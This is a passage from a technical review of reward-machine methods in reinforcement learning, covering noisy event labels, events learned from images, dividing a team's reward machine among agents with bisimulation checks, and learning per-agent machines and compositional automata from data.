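| Task | 2024 version | 2026 version |
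|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Similar at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 | Similar at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Similar at 0.9 and 0.8, worse at 0.5 | Similar at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | Similar at 0.9, worse at 0.8 and 0.5 | Similar at 0.9, worse at 0.8 |
| Touch moving balls in a given order | Not tested | Solved at 0.9 and 0.8 |

These noise levels are milder than they look. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor that errs on only about one reading in 200 gives detections that are right 80% of the time.

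The main advance since 2024 is that the method can handle environments with continuous positions and speeds. The new version uses a neural network, whereas the old one stored action values in a table and rounded its beliefs, which confined it to grids. In earlier experiments with noise on every sensor, Parać and colleagues found that runs at the 0.5 level didn't finish within 24 hours and that about 0.75 was the practical limit. The 2026 experiments left out the 0.5 level, so they don't show that the new version tolerates more noise.

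The 2026 comparison with other learners gave clearer results. A method that assumes the labels are correct did well in the office without noise but much worse with it. A recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, did not reliably solve any of the office tasks. It was slower on two of the three ball tasks and made no progress on the third, which had the longest sequence.

Longer tasks remain difficult. At the 0.8 level, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. A learner needs some traces without errors, and the share of such traces shrinks exponentially with task length. On the four-location task at this level, the search for machines took 27% of the running time on average and 75% in the worst case.

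The learned machine may describe the sensors as well as the task. When all the relevant sensors were noisy in the coffee task, agents using the machine Prob-IRM learned did better than agents using the correct one. At each step, the correct machine had a small chance of moving to its final node by mistake, and over a long episode these chances added up and could end the episode early. The learned machine moved towards its final node more slowly, which makes it better for an agent with these sensors but a less faithful description of the task.

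If the agent could reach the office only through the coffee room, the shortest machine would leave out the coffee even with perfect sensors, just as the taxi's smallest machine left out the pick-up.

### Events learned from images

Prob-IRM starts with a list of named events. A learner that has only images must also learn what counts as an event, and a person may not be able to interpret the events it learns.

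Baert and colleagues define events by clustering similar video frames from robot demonstrations. A pretrained image network converts each frame to a list of numbers, and the frame closest to the centre of each cluster becomes the prototype for an event. The event occurs whenever the current frame is close enough to its prototype. The method inferred the correct reward machine in all five block tasks, and agents trained on these machines placed blocks about as accurately as agents whose hand-written machine used exact block positions. However, the researchers had to tune three settings for each task, and sometimes a frame didn't match its prototype even though the blocks were in place, which left the agent stuck at a node until the episode ended.

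A person looking at a prototype may see a red block on a green one, but can't tell from the picture whether the colours matter, or the position on the table, or both. The frequency of a frame is also only indirect evidence that it marks a sub-goal. The demonstrations came from a scripted expert, but a person who pauses to think might create clusters unrelated to the task.

Neural reward machines learn events from rewards instead. In the original version, *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the task's machine is known and a neural network learns to map states to its symbols. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the machine too. Their network gives each observation a probability pₜ(j) for each symbol j. Each symbol has a matrix T(j) of transition probabilities, and a matrix R links nodes to rewards:

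qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ(j) · qₜ₋₁T(j), and r̂ₜ = qₜR.

Here qₜ is the belief over nodes and r̂ₜ is the predicted distribution over possible rewards. Everything is differentiable, so ordinary neural network training can adjust the symbols, transitions and outputs together until the predictions match the observed rewards.

Dewidar and Umili tested this on eight tasks, such as visiting two items while avoiding a third, with either coordinates or 64-by-64-pixel images as input. Agents that used the learned machine generally got more reward than agents with a recurrent network, especially in tasks with something to avoid. They gave the learner the true number of symbols, five, and either 5 or 30 nodes.

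These results concern rewards, and the paper doesn't check what the symbols mean. The symbols may well not match a person's concepts. One task is to visit two items in either order, so swapping their symbols changes no reward. Another has two items to avoid, so the learner could use one symbol for both. *Neural Reward Machines* calls such errors "unremovable reasoning shortcuts" and gives an algorithm for finding them when the machine is known. The transitions may also be hard to read, because they can remain probabilistic after training and there are 4,500 of them with 5 symbols and 30 nodes. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) notes that neural reward machines also have trouble when rewards are sparse, and trains the symbol network across many tasks to reduce the problem.

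Two recent methods keep events readable by restricting how they can be defined. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with formulas about the raw state, so a transition might require x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 7. Its algorithm learns the machine from observed rewards, using formulas or templates that the user provides, and performs as well as existing methods that need a labelling function. The formulas are readable if their variables are, so this works for coordinates but not for pixels.

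*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a description of the task, rather than observed behaviour, into named events and a reward machine. A vision-language model then labels the events in each image. Because these labels are noisy, the agent keeps a belief over the machine's nodes, as in Prob-IRM. It also uses facts about the environment, such as that a drawer can't open until someone unlocks it, to discount false detections. In all three test domains, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with other rewards based on vision-language models. The method still needs correct labels for some trajectories to estimate how often the vision-language model misses each event or reports it falsely. These error rates show how reliably each symbol matches the event it names.

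## How is a team's reward machine divided among its agents?

Even with a reward machine for the whole team, such as the eight-node machine for the task with three agents and three buttons, the agents still have to learn to carry out the task. The two obvious ways of training them both have problems.

A central learner chooses an action for every agent at once. In the buttons task, each agent stands on one of 100 cells and has five actions, so every extra agent multiplies the number of action values by 500. Neary and colleagues put the total for three agents at about two billion.

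Alternatively, each agent can learn separately and treat its teammates as part of the environment, but that environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. Early in training, A₁ gains nothing by pressing the yellow button, since A₂ hasn't yet learned to go to the green one. Once A₂ has learned this, A₁'s low estimate of the value of pressing the yellow button is out of date. If the agents share a reward, one of them may also learn to stand still, because it earns as much as the teammates who finish the task.

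Neary and colleagues avoid these problems by training each agent alone on its own projection of the team's machine.

### Projecting the team machine

In the team's machine for the buttons task, the yellow event leads from u_I to u₁, and the green event from u₁ to u₂. Nodes u₂ to u₅ record who is standing on the red button: nobody at u₂, only A₂ at u₃, only A₃ at u₄, and both at u₅. The red event leads from u₅ to u₆, and the goal event from u₆ to u₇.

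Projection turns this machine into one for a single agent:

1. Choose the agent's local event set. Every event of the team must belong to at least one agent's set.
2. Merge any two nodes that are joined by an event outside the set, because the agent can't tell when the machine moves between them.
3. If an event in the set now leads from one merged node to two different nodes, merge those two as well. Repeat until every event has a single destination.
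4. Keep the transitions for the events in the set. A merged node is final if it contains a final node of the team's machine, and entering it earns a reward of 1.

A₁ observes only yellow, red and goal. It does not observe green, which joins u₁ to u₂, or the events for stepping on and off the red button, which join u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅, so these five nodes merge into one. The resulting machine has four nodes: press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal, and finished.

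| Agent | Local event set | Nodes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | yellow, red, goal | {u_I}, {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅}, {u₆}, {u₇} |
| A₂ | yellow, green, A₂ on or off red, red | {u_I}, {u₁}, {u₂, u₄}, {u₃, u₅}, {u₆, u₇} |
| A₃ | green, A₃ on or off red, red | {u_I, u₁}, {u₂, u₃}, {u₄, u₅}, {u₆, u₇} |

Step 3 changes nothing here. For example, A₂ stepping onto the red button leads from u₂ to u₃ and from u₄ to u₅, but step 2 has already merged u₃ with u₅.

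With 100 cells, five actions and reward machines of 4, 5 and 4 nodes, the three agents need 2,000, 2,500 and 2,000 action values, for a total of 6,500 instead of two billion.

### Do the parts add up to the whole?

To check a division, Neary and colleagues put the local machines back together and compare the result with the original. The parallel composition of several machines runs them side by side under these rules:

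- An event that belongs to one agent's set moves only that agent's machine.
- A shared event moves the machines of all the agents that share it, and it can occur only if each of those machines has a transition for it.
- The composition is at a final node when every machine in it is.

The buttons task has 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations of local nodes, but only eight are reachable. For example, the red event requires A₂'s machine to be at {u₃, u₅} and A₃'s to be at {u₄, u₅}, which happens only when both agents are on the button.

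Two machines are bisimilar if their nodes can be paired so that the initial nodes form a pair, the nodes in each pair are either both final or both not final, and whenever one node in a pair can take an event, the other can take it too and the resulting nodes also form a pair. In the buttons task, each of the eight reachable combinations pairs with one node of the team's machine, so the composition and the original are bisimilar. A program can check this by running the two machines in step and looking for a mismatch, as it would to check input-output equivalence. This takes time proportional to the number of events times the total number of nodes. However, the number of nodes in the composition can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, if ten agents are heading for ten separate goals, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of who has arrived.

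If the team's machine R is bisimilar to the composition of its projections R₁, …, R_N, then for every event sequence ξ,

R(ξ) = 1 if and only if Rᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

Here 1 means that the sequence completes the task, and Pᵢ(ξ) is ξ with all events outside agent i's set deleted. The proof uses bisimilarity, which means that R reaches a final node exactly when the composition does. The composition reaches one exactly when all the local machines do, and agent i's machine reads only Pᵢ(ξ).

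The published theorem also states that whenever the team's task is incomplete, every local task is incomplete. This is too strong, because once the red button is down, A₂ and A₃ have finished their parts while A₁ still has to reach the goal. The proof supports only the weaker claim that at least one local task is incomplete.

The theorem is about event sequences, so Neary and colleagues need further conditions to apply it to agents moving around a grid. Agents must synchronise on shared events, so that A₁ and A₂ both register the yellow press or neither does. Each agent must be able to report its events from its own position and node, at most one per step, and an event must occur exactly when all the agents that share it report it. They also assume that an agent's movements depend only on its own state and action.

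Removing yellow from A₁'s event set shows why the condition on reporting matters. Neary and colleagues give this as an example of a bad choice, because A₁'s machine no longer includes pressing the yellow button. The composition is still bisimilar to the team's machine, since A₂'s machine contains yellow. But A₂ can't tell from its own position whether A₁ has pressed the button, and no agent learns to press it.

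### A division that fails the check

*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2025) describes a task that fails the bisimulation check. During a flood, agent 1 must close a pipe (P) and unlock a door (D), in either order. Agent 2 must wait until the door is unlocked and then power a generator (G). Powering the generator before agent 1 has closed the pipe is unsafe and fails the task.

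In the team's machine, opening the door first leads to u₂, and closing the pipe as well leads to u₃. G leads from u₂ to the unsafe node u₄ and from u₃ to the final node u₅. Agent 2 observes only D and G, so step 2 of the projection merges u₂ with u₃. G now leads from the merged node to both u₄ and u₅, so step 3 merges those too, and agent 2 gets its reward whether the team succeeds or fails.

The division fails on the sequence D, G, P. Agent 1's machine reads D, P and Agent 2's reads D, G, and both accept, even though the team's machine enters the unsafe node at the second event.

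When the check fails, Neary and colleagues suggest giving the agents more events to observe. Adding P to agent 2's set works here, but agent 1 must then report the state of the pipe, which the agents may have no way to communicate.

### How often will the team succeed?

Under the conditions above, the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its own. Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i completes its local task and V the probability that the team succeeds. Then

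max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the team's probability of success is at least 2.85 − 2 = 0.85 and at most 0.95. The team reaches the lower bound if no two agents ever fail in the same run, because their 5% failure rates then add up to 15%, and the upper bound if all three always fail together. With independent failures, the team would succeed with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, close to the lower bound.

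The lower bound weakens quickly as the team grows. If each of ten agents succeeds with probability 0.95, the bound on the team's success probability is 0.5, and it falls to 0 if each succeeds with probability 0.9. But a task's structure can give a better answer than the formula. In the buttons task, A₁ can't finish until A₂ and A₃ have, so the team's success rate equals A₁'s.

These probabilities are for agents acting together. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time in solo training, with reliable simulated teammates, may do worse in the real team, and the bounds don't give the size of the drop.

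### Training the agents one at a time

The training algorithm is decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM). Each agent practises in the environment without its teammates and, as in JIRP, updates the action values for all the nodes of its machine at every step. Whenever the agent can report a shared event, the program simulates its teammates' agreement with a fixed probability, 0.3 in the experiments. A₁ therefore waits only about three steps on average for a red press that would take its real teammates much longer. After training, the agents act together and communicate only to confirm shared events.

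Neary and colleagues tested DQPRM on 10-by-10 grids, with ten runs per task and a 2% chance of slipping on each move. They compared it with a central learner, independent learners, and a hierarchical method in which each agent learns both when to choose a sub-task and how to carry it out. The independent and hierarchical learners received extra memory, such as which buttons were already down.

| Task | Result |
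|---|---|
| Two agents meet, then go to separate goals | DQPRM learned over ten times faster than the central learner. The hierarchical method did slightly better than DQPRM. |
| Ten agents meet, then go to separate goals | Only DQPRM learned to complete the task in the training time allowed. |
| Three agents and three buttons | DQPRM's solution was 20 steps shorter than the hierarchical method's. |

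The central learner was tested only on the two-agent task because larger teams needed too much memory. The researchers think the hierarchical method performed worse in the buttons task because its restricted set of options ruled out the best policies.

The ten-agent result is impressive, but the task suits the method. The agents depend on each other only at the meeting point, so training each agent alone leaves out very little. DQPRM also starts with more information than the other methods, because someone has already written a correct team machine and chosen the event sets.

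### Using facts about the environment

The generator task fails the bisimulation check because of the sequence D, G, P, but this sequence can't occur in the actual grid. A one-way ramp separates the pipe from the door, so agent 1 can't go back to the pipe once it has unlocked the door. To finish its own task, it must close the pipe first, so the generator is safe by the time agent 2 sees the door open.

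Corazza and colleagues let an expert state such facts in temporal logic, for instance "after D, P never happens". A program converts the statement into a small automaton C that rejects any sequence violating it. The relaxed check then compares the team's machine with the composition of the local machines after combining each of them with C:

R ∥ C ≅ (R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N) ∥ C,

where ∥ means parallel composition and ≅ means bisimilar. Differences between the two sides no longer count if they arise only on sequences that C rejects. If the expert's statement is true of the environment, passing this check gives the same guarantee as before for every sequence that can occur, along with the same bounds on team success. Any division that passes the strict check also passes the relaxed one.

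The guarantee covers completing the task but doesn't limit the harm when an agent makes a mistake. If agent 1 opens the door first, agent 2 will still power the generator in a flooded building.

The same kind of knowledge can shorten training. Once agent 1 has opened the door with the pipe still leaking, the agents can no longer earn a reward, so the program ends the episode and starts a new one. Corazza and colleagues also fix an omission in the original model, which doesn't account for coloured regions that open when someone presses a button. Their version lets an agent's movements depend on the current node of its local machine.

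They compared separate training with a central learner on three tasks:

- **Generator (50 runs):** separate training took about a tenth as many steps to converge.
- **Laboratory (50 runs):** two agents respond to either a fire, which only agent 1 can detect, or a radioactive spill, which only agent 2 can detect. Separate training again needed far fewer steps.
- **Buttons (10 runs):** the central learner had only two runs, on a machine with 515 GB of memory, and did not converge within a million steps.

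Expert knowledge also improved the central learner in the generator task, so part of the gain has nothing to do with dividing the machine.

### Learning which division works best

Many divisions may pass the check for the same task. A 2023 method by Smith, Neary and Topcu lists the valid ones automatically and scores them higher if they give agents few events and spread the events evenly. Several divisions often tie for the best score, and the score doesn't reflect the environment's layout, so the method may assign a button to the agent furthest from it.

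Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, keep the ten highest-scoring divisions and learn which one works best while the agents train. Their method, LOTaD, runs as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, choose one of the ten divisions. The choice favours those whose local tasks have earned the most reward, with a bonus for divisions that the team has rarely tried.
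2. Let all the agents act together. They share one neural network, which receives an agent's observation, the chosen division, the agent's node in its local machine, and the current node of the team's machine.
3. Reward each agent for finishing its local task, and add a small reward if the team finishes the whole task.
4. Update the network and the estimates for the local tasks, then return to step 1.

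Because all the divisions share a network, an agent that has learned a skill under one division, such as reaching the headquarters, can use it under another.

The team's node and the small team reward address cases where agents get in each other's way, which DQPRM's assumptions rule out. In the repairs task, two of three agents must meet at a headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. Both stations are in a hazardous region that admits one agent at a time. An agent that has visited the yellow station has finished its local task and has no reason to leave, so it blocks the agent assigned to the red one, and the team is stuck even though the division is valid. If the blocking agent can see that the team's task is unfinished, it can learn to move out of the way.

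Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD on five tasks (repairs, two button tasks, and two versions of a cooperative cooking game), with five runs each. In all five, it earned more reward than a single division chosen in advance, and more than giving every agent the whole team machine. The plots show LOTaD's best division at each point in training, which favours it somewhat. Without the information about the team's task, LOTaD largely failed at repairs and learned more slowly in a cramped kitchen, but it did about as well in the tasks where agents couldn't obstruct each other.

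In a task with four buttons, learning was harder when the set of candidate divisions was very small or very large. A small set may not contain a good division, and a large one takes longer to explore. According to the appendix to *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, the result can be no better than the best candidate.

LOTaD gives up part of what projection was meant to achieve, because the agents have to train together and each one must be told about every event to keep track of the team's node. So in the flood example, agent 2 would need to know about the pipe after all.

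### Building the machines from a model of the task

The methods above all start from a hand-written team machine. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) generates both the team's machine and the local ones from a simplified model of the environment and a goal.

For the buttons task, the user's model has five states: no buttons pressed, yellow pressed, yellow and green pressed, all three pressed, and goal reached. It lists high-level actions, such as "press green", and specifies which agents can take them in each state and what each agent can observe. The goal is a formula that is true when the team has a strategy for eventually reaching the goal state.

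A program called a model checker then searches for such a strategy. Each agent must act the same way in any two states it can't tell apart, so the strategy never relies on information an agent lacks. The states the strategy passes through become the nodes of the team's machine. To get an agent's local machine, the method merges the states that look the same to that agent. A₁ can't see the green button, so its local machine has the same four stages as under projection. If a task has a condition that must hold throughout, such as never stepping on a decoration, each machine also has an error node.

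This construction needs no bisimulation check. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the local machines together give the same reward as the team's machine whenever the events follow the chosen strategy. This guarantee is narrower than bisimilarity, which covers every event sequence. It also depends on the user's model being accurate, meaning that the agents can carry out each of its steps in the real environment.

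In the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous, agents trained with generated machines learned about as fast as agents trained with the machines of Neary and colleagues. A team of 25 agents learned to complete the rendezvous in about as many steps as the team of ten, but the model checker took 23 hours to find the strategy, which made planning the bottleneck at that size.

In another experiment, two pursuers in a continuous environment had to catch three moving targets, the last of them together. The separately trained agents learned two versions of this task, while a centrally trained pair never completed either. But the centrally trained pair had no reward machine to track its progress, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from dividing the task.

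A machine built from one strategy also fixes choices that the task leaves open. In an office task where an agent can collect coffee and mail in either order, the generated machine required the mail first. Compared with a hand-written machine that allowed both orders, it sped up learning with ordinary Q-learning but slowed it down with an algorithm that also updates the values for other nodes at every step. If the coffee had been much closer, the fixed order could have led to a longer route. Allowing several strategies would avoid this for a single agent, but a team would then have to agree on which one to follow.

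## How are the agents' separate machines learned from data?

Projection needs a correct machine for the whole team, and usually someone has to write it. If nobody can, a program can learn the team's machine from records of everything the team did and then project it, or it can learn a small machine for each agent directly from that agent's own records. In *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo (2023) proposed the second approach and tried both.

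### One team machine or several small ones

Ardon and colleagues expected the team's machine to be hard to learn because finding a smallest machine is NP-complete, and adding agents means more nodes, more events and longer traces. In the buttons task, the team's machine has eight nodes and eight events, so its transition table has 64 entries, each of which could be any of the eight nodes. That gives 8⁶⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible tables, compared with 4¹², or about 17 million, for A₁'s machine, which has four nodes and three events. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible tables for A₂'s machine and 4 × 10⁹ for A₃'s. A good solver doesn't try every table, but it still has far more to rule out for the team's machine than for any single agent's.

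Learning the team's machine failed in both tests. In the buttons task, the search reached its one-hour limit. In a task where two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, the team never succeeded in a million steps, so the program had no successful trace to learn from.

The approach could still work. The timeout occurred in one search program, and the faster node-merging method of Xu and colleagues might have found a machine, though perhaps not the smallest. The meeting task failed because exploration didn't produce the necessary traces. Recordings of a team that already succeeds would have supplied them.

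### Learning one machine per agent

The method alternates between learning how to act and learning the machine:

1. Each agent starts with an initial node and a final node, with no transition between them.
2. The agent acts alone in its own copy of the environment and records the labels it observes. As in JIRP, it updates the action values for all the nodes at every step.
3. If the environment signals that the agent has completed its part of the task, the program stores the trace as a goal trace. It also stores every shorter beginning of that trace as an incomplete trace, since the episode would have ended earlier if one of them had been enough. It then learns a new machine.
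4. If the machine reaches its final node without this signal, the trace is a counterexample. The program adds it to the incomplete traces and learns a new machine.
5. If time runs out, the program stores the trace as incomplete but keeps the current machine.
6. Whenever the machine changes, the agent resets its action values.

A new machine must end at the final node on every goal trace and at some other node on every incomplete trace. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, searches for transitions that meet these conditions and writes them as rules, such as "the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ at time T if yellow occurs at time T". If no set of rules meets the conditions, the program adds a node and searches again, so the machine it finds always has as few nodes as possible.

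Suppose A₃ records the goal trace green, on red, off red, on red, red. This also gives five incomplete traces, from the empty trace to the one that stops just before the final event, red. None of these five contains the event red, so the smallest machine that fits all six traces has only two nodes and finishes as soon as red occurs. The learner will add nodes for the earlier steps only if its data also includes runs where red occurs too early.

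For A₂, the program found all five nodes of the projected machine, so A₂ must have recorded some runs of this kind. But the program missed one transition, so the learned machine stays at the node for standing on the red button even after A₂ steps off it. Ardon and colleagues explain that the missing transition doesn't help A₂ reach its goal, so a learner looking for the smallest machine leaves it out.

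The error is harmless in the real task, because the red event can't occur while A₂ is off the button. But if the other two machines are correct, the three together accept the sequence yellow, green, A₂ on, A₂ off, A₃ on, red, goal, and the team's machine doesn't, so they would fail the strict bisimulation check. They could still pass Corazza and colleagues' relaxed check if an expert stated that red never occurs while A₂ is off the button.

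Ardon and colleagues tested the method on 7-by-7 grids with five random seeds. They trained the agents separately and evaluated them together:

| Task | Team machine | One machine per agent | No machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents and three buttons | Search timed out after one hour | Reached the maximum reward of 1 | Needed more training, but the final policy took fewer steps |
| Two agents meet, then go to separate goals | No success in a million steps | Reached the maximum reward of 1 | Did not solve the task |

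Teams with hand-written machines also reached the maximum reward in both tasks. The comparison between the first two columns favours the agents with separate machines. Each of these agents had its own completion signal and practised with simulated teammates, while the team produced a goal trace only when it succeeded as a whole.

### What the agents have to be told

The completion signal is a strong requirement because whoever programs it has to know that A₂'s part ends when the red button is pressed, even if they don't know the steps that lead up to the press.

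Records of a team may not include such a signal. If the team succeeds and the division is valid, every agent has completed its part by the end of the run, so each agent's full log can serve as a goal trace. A shorter portion from the start of the log may also contain the completed part, because an agent may finish early and then wander. If the team fails, at least one agent hasn't completed its part, but the outcome alone doesn't show which.

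Each agent also needs to know its local event set and which of those events it shares with other agents. If a sensor misreads a shared event, the agents may get stuck because they fail to synchronise. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* deals with misread labels, but only for a single agent. It also reports that an agent following its current machine tends to record successes along one path, with few failures or alternative routes, a problem that could affect a team too. The paper addresses this by generating extra example traces from the current machine.

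Solo training assumes that agents never interfere with each other. *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) instead lets an agent's next state depend on the states and actions of its neighbours in a network. Each agent estimates the value of an action using only information from agents within a set number of links. This is a good approximation because the influence of other agents shrinks exponentially with distance. In a simulation of pandemic control, the method earned 119% more reward than the baseline. However, a designer supplies each agent's reward machine.

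The simulated teammates can also affect the learned machine, because the traces depend on when the simulator allows each shared event. If the simulator never signalled red too early, A₂ would learn a two-node machine that just waits for red.

A limited search found no paper from 2024 to 2026 that learns a separate machine for each member of a cooperating team. In related work, FORM, a first-order method by Ardon and colleagues, has several agents learn policies for one shared machine. LOTaD, from *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, learns which division of the task works best and accounts for agents obstructing each other, but it needs the team's machine to be given.

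### When nobody knows the division

Automata researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a system's components synchronize on shared events, but the number of components and the events each one uses are unknown. Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning Through Alphabet Refinement*, learn both the components and which events belong to each. Their learner needs a list of all the events and a teacher that answers membership and equivalence queries about the whole system.

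A membership query asks whether the system can perform a given sequence of events. Write Obs(σ) = + if it can perform σ and − if it can't. As in the projection theorem, let Pᵢ(σ) be σ with all events outside group i deleted. Let Obsᵢ(ρ) = + if at least one observed sequence that the system can perform becomes ρ after this deletion. A division into groups fits the observations exactly when, for every observed σ,

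Obs(σ) = + if and only if Obsᵢ(Pᵢ(σ)) = + for every group i.

If a sequence is impossible but every group has seen its own part of it in some possible sequence, then no set of separate machines for these groups can be right. At least one group needs to observe more events.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put every event in its own group and start a learner for each group.
2. Let each learner build a machine from membership queries about the whole system.
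3. Compose the machines and submit the result in an equivalence query.
4. If the teacher returns a counterexample that fits the current division, pass it to the learners so that they can correct their machines.
5. If the counterexample contradicts the division, add a group of events that resolves the conflict and remove any group that another one contains. Repeat until the division fits all the observations, then start new learners.

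Take a building with a locked door. Agent 1 can unlock it with a key or a code and then open it. Agent 2 sees the door open and can then enter. Once an event becomes possible, it stays possible. This example follows the same course as one by Henry and colleagues:

| Groups | What the learners conclude | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| {key}, {code}, {open}, {enter} | Key and code are always possible, open and enter never | key, open |
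| {key, open}, {code}, {enter} | Open is possible after key | code, open |
| {key, code, open}, {enter} | Open is possible after key or code, enter never | key, open, enter |
| {key, code, open}, {open, enter} | Enter is possible after open | None |

The first counterexample contradicts the division because "open" is impossible on its own but possible after "key". A learner that observes only "open" can't tell these two cases apart, so the algorithm puts "key" and "open" in one group.

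The second counterexample takes two corrections. The algorithm first adds the group {code, open}, but this isn't enough. The group {key, open} allows "open" without "key" because that happened in the run that used the code, and {code, open} allows "open" without "code" because that happened in the run that used the key. Both groups would therefore allow "open" with the door still locked, and only a group with all three events can rule this out.

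After the third counterexample, the algorithm can resolve the conflict by adding either {open, enter} or {key, enter}, which are equally small. If it adds {key, enter}, it will need another correction after an example of someone entering with the code, and it may end up with three groups. The composed machine would still be right, but the division would make it look as if agent 2 needed to know about the key.

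The groups may not correspond to agents. In the buttons task, "green" is impossible at first and becomes possible after "yellow", so the first new group would contain both events, even though A₁ presses yellow and A₂ presses green. A division that fits the observations still fits them when a group is enlarged, so someone who knows which agent causes which event could combine groups until each agent has one.

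The method also learns which sequences are possible rather than which ones earn a reward. This makes little difference in the buttons task, because the goal event can occur only when everything else is done. In the patrol task, however, the agent can visit the rooms in any order, so the learner would need an extra event that occurs exactly when the agent earns its reward.

### How the learners share one system

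The learners can query only the whole system, so a query about one agent may depend on what another agent has done. For example, "open, enter" concerns agent 2, but the system can't perform this sequence until agent 1 has unlocked the door. The program therefore searches earlier successful runs for a way to make the shared event happen, and submits "key, open, enter" instead. If it finds no such run, it returns "unknown".

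A negative answer means the system can't perform the sequence, so at least one component must be blocking it, but the answer doesn't show which one. A failed team run presents the same problem. A learner may therefore wrongly record that its own component can't perform its part of the sequence. If a later run shows that the component can, the learner returns to the table it had before the mistake.

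Henry and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates with a composed machine that allows exactly the same sequences as the system, provided the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. Each change of division connects more events, so the division can change only finitely many times. In the worst case, all the events end up in one group, and the method learns the whole system at once.

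They tested the method on more than 630 systems. These included 300 random systems with four to nine components each, and 328 systems derived from Petri nets, a standard way of modelling processes that run in parallel. They also used two realistic models of adjustable size, one of cloud operations and one of producers and consumers sharing a buffer. The table gives the number of membership queries for three of the realistic systems:

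| System | States | Division unknown | Division given | Whole system with L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operations, small | 690 | 7,686 | 880 | 2,740,128 |
| Cloud operations, large | 10,824 | 33,616 | 9,532 | 91,178,900 |
| Producers and consumers | 30,344 | 2,454 | 1,269 | 222,567,729 |

In the last row, the new method needed about 90,000 times fewer membership queries than L*. Not knowing the division increased the number of queries by a factor of two to nine. The method found ten components in the large cloud model, where the given division had six.

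The new method used fewer queries but sometimes took more computing time. On the large cloud model it took 709 seconds, compared with 143 for L*, because it needs a SAT solver to build a smallest machine from a table with unknown entries. The teacher in these tests was a program that answered almost instantly, but if each query took one second on a real system, L* would need nearly three years for its membership queries and the new method would need a little over nine hours.

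The gains depend on how much happens in parallel. Many of the Petri net systems mostly run one stage after another, and for these the method needed more equivalence queries than L*. In the buttons task, each agent also mostly waits for the one before it, so the method would probably help little there. It should do better when ten agents head for ten separate goals at the same time.

Even with unlimited queries, the learned components may differ from the real ones. If agent 1 could never open the door, no query to the whole system would show whether agent 2 was ready to enter.

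### Testing each component separately

Direct access to the components removes this ambiguity. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (Fujinami, Waga and colleagues, 2025) considers an engineer who assembles a product from other companies' parts. The engineer can't see inside the parts but knows how they are connected, and can test each one separately as well as the whole system. A team of agents already trained by someone else could present a similar situation.

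Each part of the system is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. All the machines move at the same time, and each one's output becomes input for the machines connected to it. Five ten-state machines have 100,000 combinations of states, but a learner that studies each machine separately has to find only 50 states.

Learning every part completely can still be wasteful, because the assembled system may never use some of a part's functions. In one test, a lighting system's brightness and motion sensors send messages through a broker. The broker can handle two message protocols for each sensor, but each sensor uses only one.

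To avoid learning functions the system never uses, Fujinami and colleagues run the current models of all the parts together and find which inputs can reach each part at each node. The learner then tests each part only on those inputs. It submits equivalence queries only for the whole system, so a part's model can differ from the part itself as long as the difference never affects the system.

In tests where the parts had unused functions, this method learned smaller machines with fewer queries than learning each part completely. When the parts had no unused functions, the two methods performed similarly. Working out the possible inputs can be slow, and in one network of eight parts it increased the learner's own computing time from a few seconds to hundreds. The largest networks the method learned had only dozens of nodes in total, because the number of possible inputs to a part grows exponentially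 with its number of incoming connections.

The same idea could improve the solo training used by Ardon and colleagues. A program could use the current models of the teammates to work out which signals can arrive and when, instead of simulating those signals at a fixed rate. Fujinami and colleagues did not test their method on reward machines.

### What can run on recordings alone

Ardon and colleagues' method needs an environment to act in, because its counterexamples come from agents that follow a wrong machine. The search for a machine is a separate step that works on any fixed set of goal and incomplete traces, so it could run on recordings if they include unfinished runs and mark when each agent completed its part.

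The two automata methods can't run on recordings alone. Alphabet refinement needs a system that can attempt any sequence the learner chooses and a teacher that finds shortest counterexamples. Componentwise learning needs to test every component and the whole system. Fujinami and colleagues replaced the teacher with random tests, but these also require a running system.

The condition for a valid division can be checked on recordings, but recordings of successful runs can never violate it. A violation always involves a sequence that the system can't perform, such as opening the door while it is locked, and recordings contain only sequences that happened. A division with every event in its own group therefore passes the check on any number of successful demonstrations, even if "key" comes before "open" in all of them.

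## How are an agent's assumptions about the others learned?

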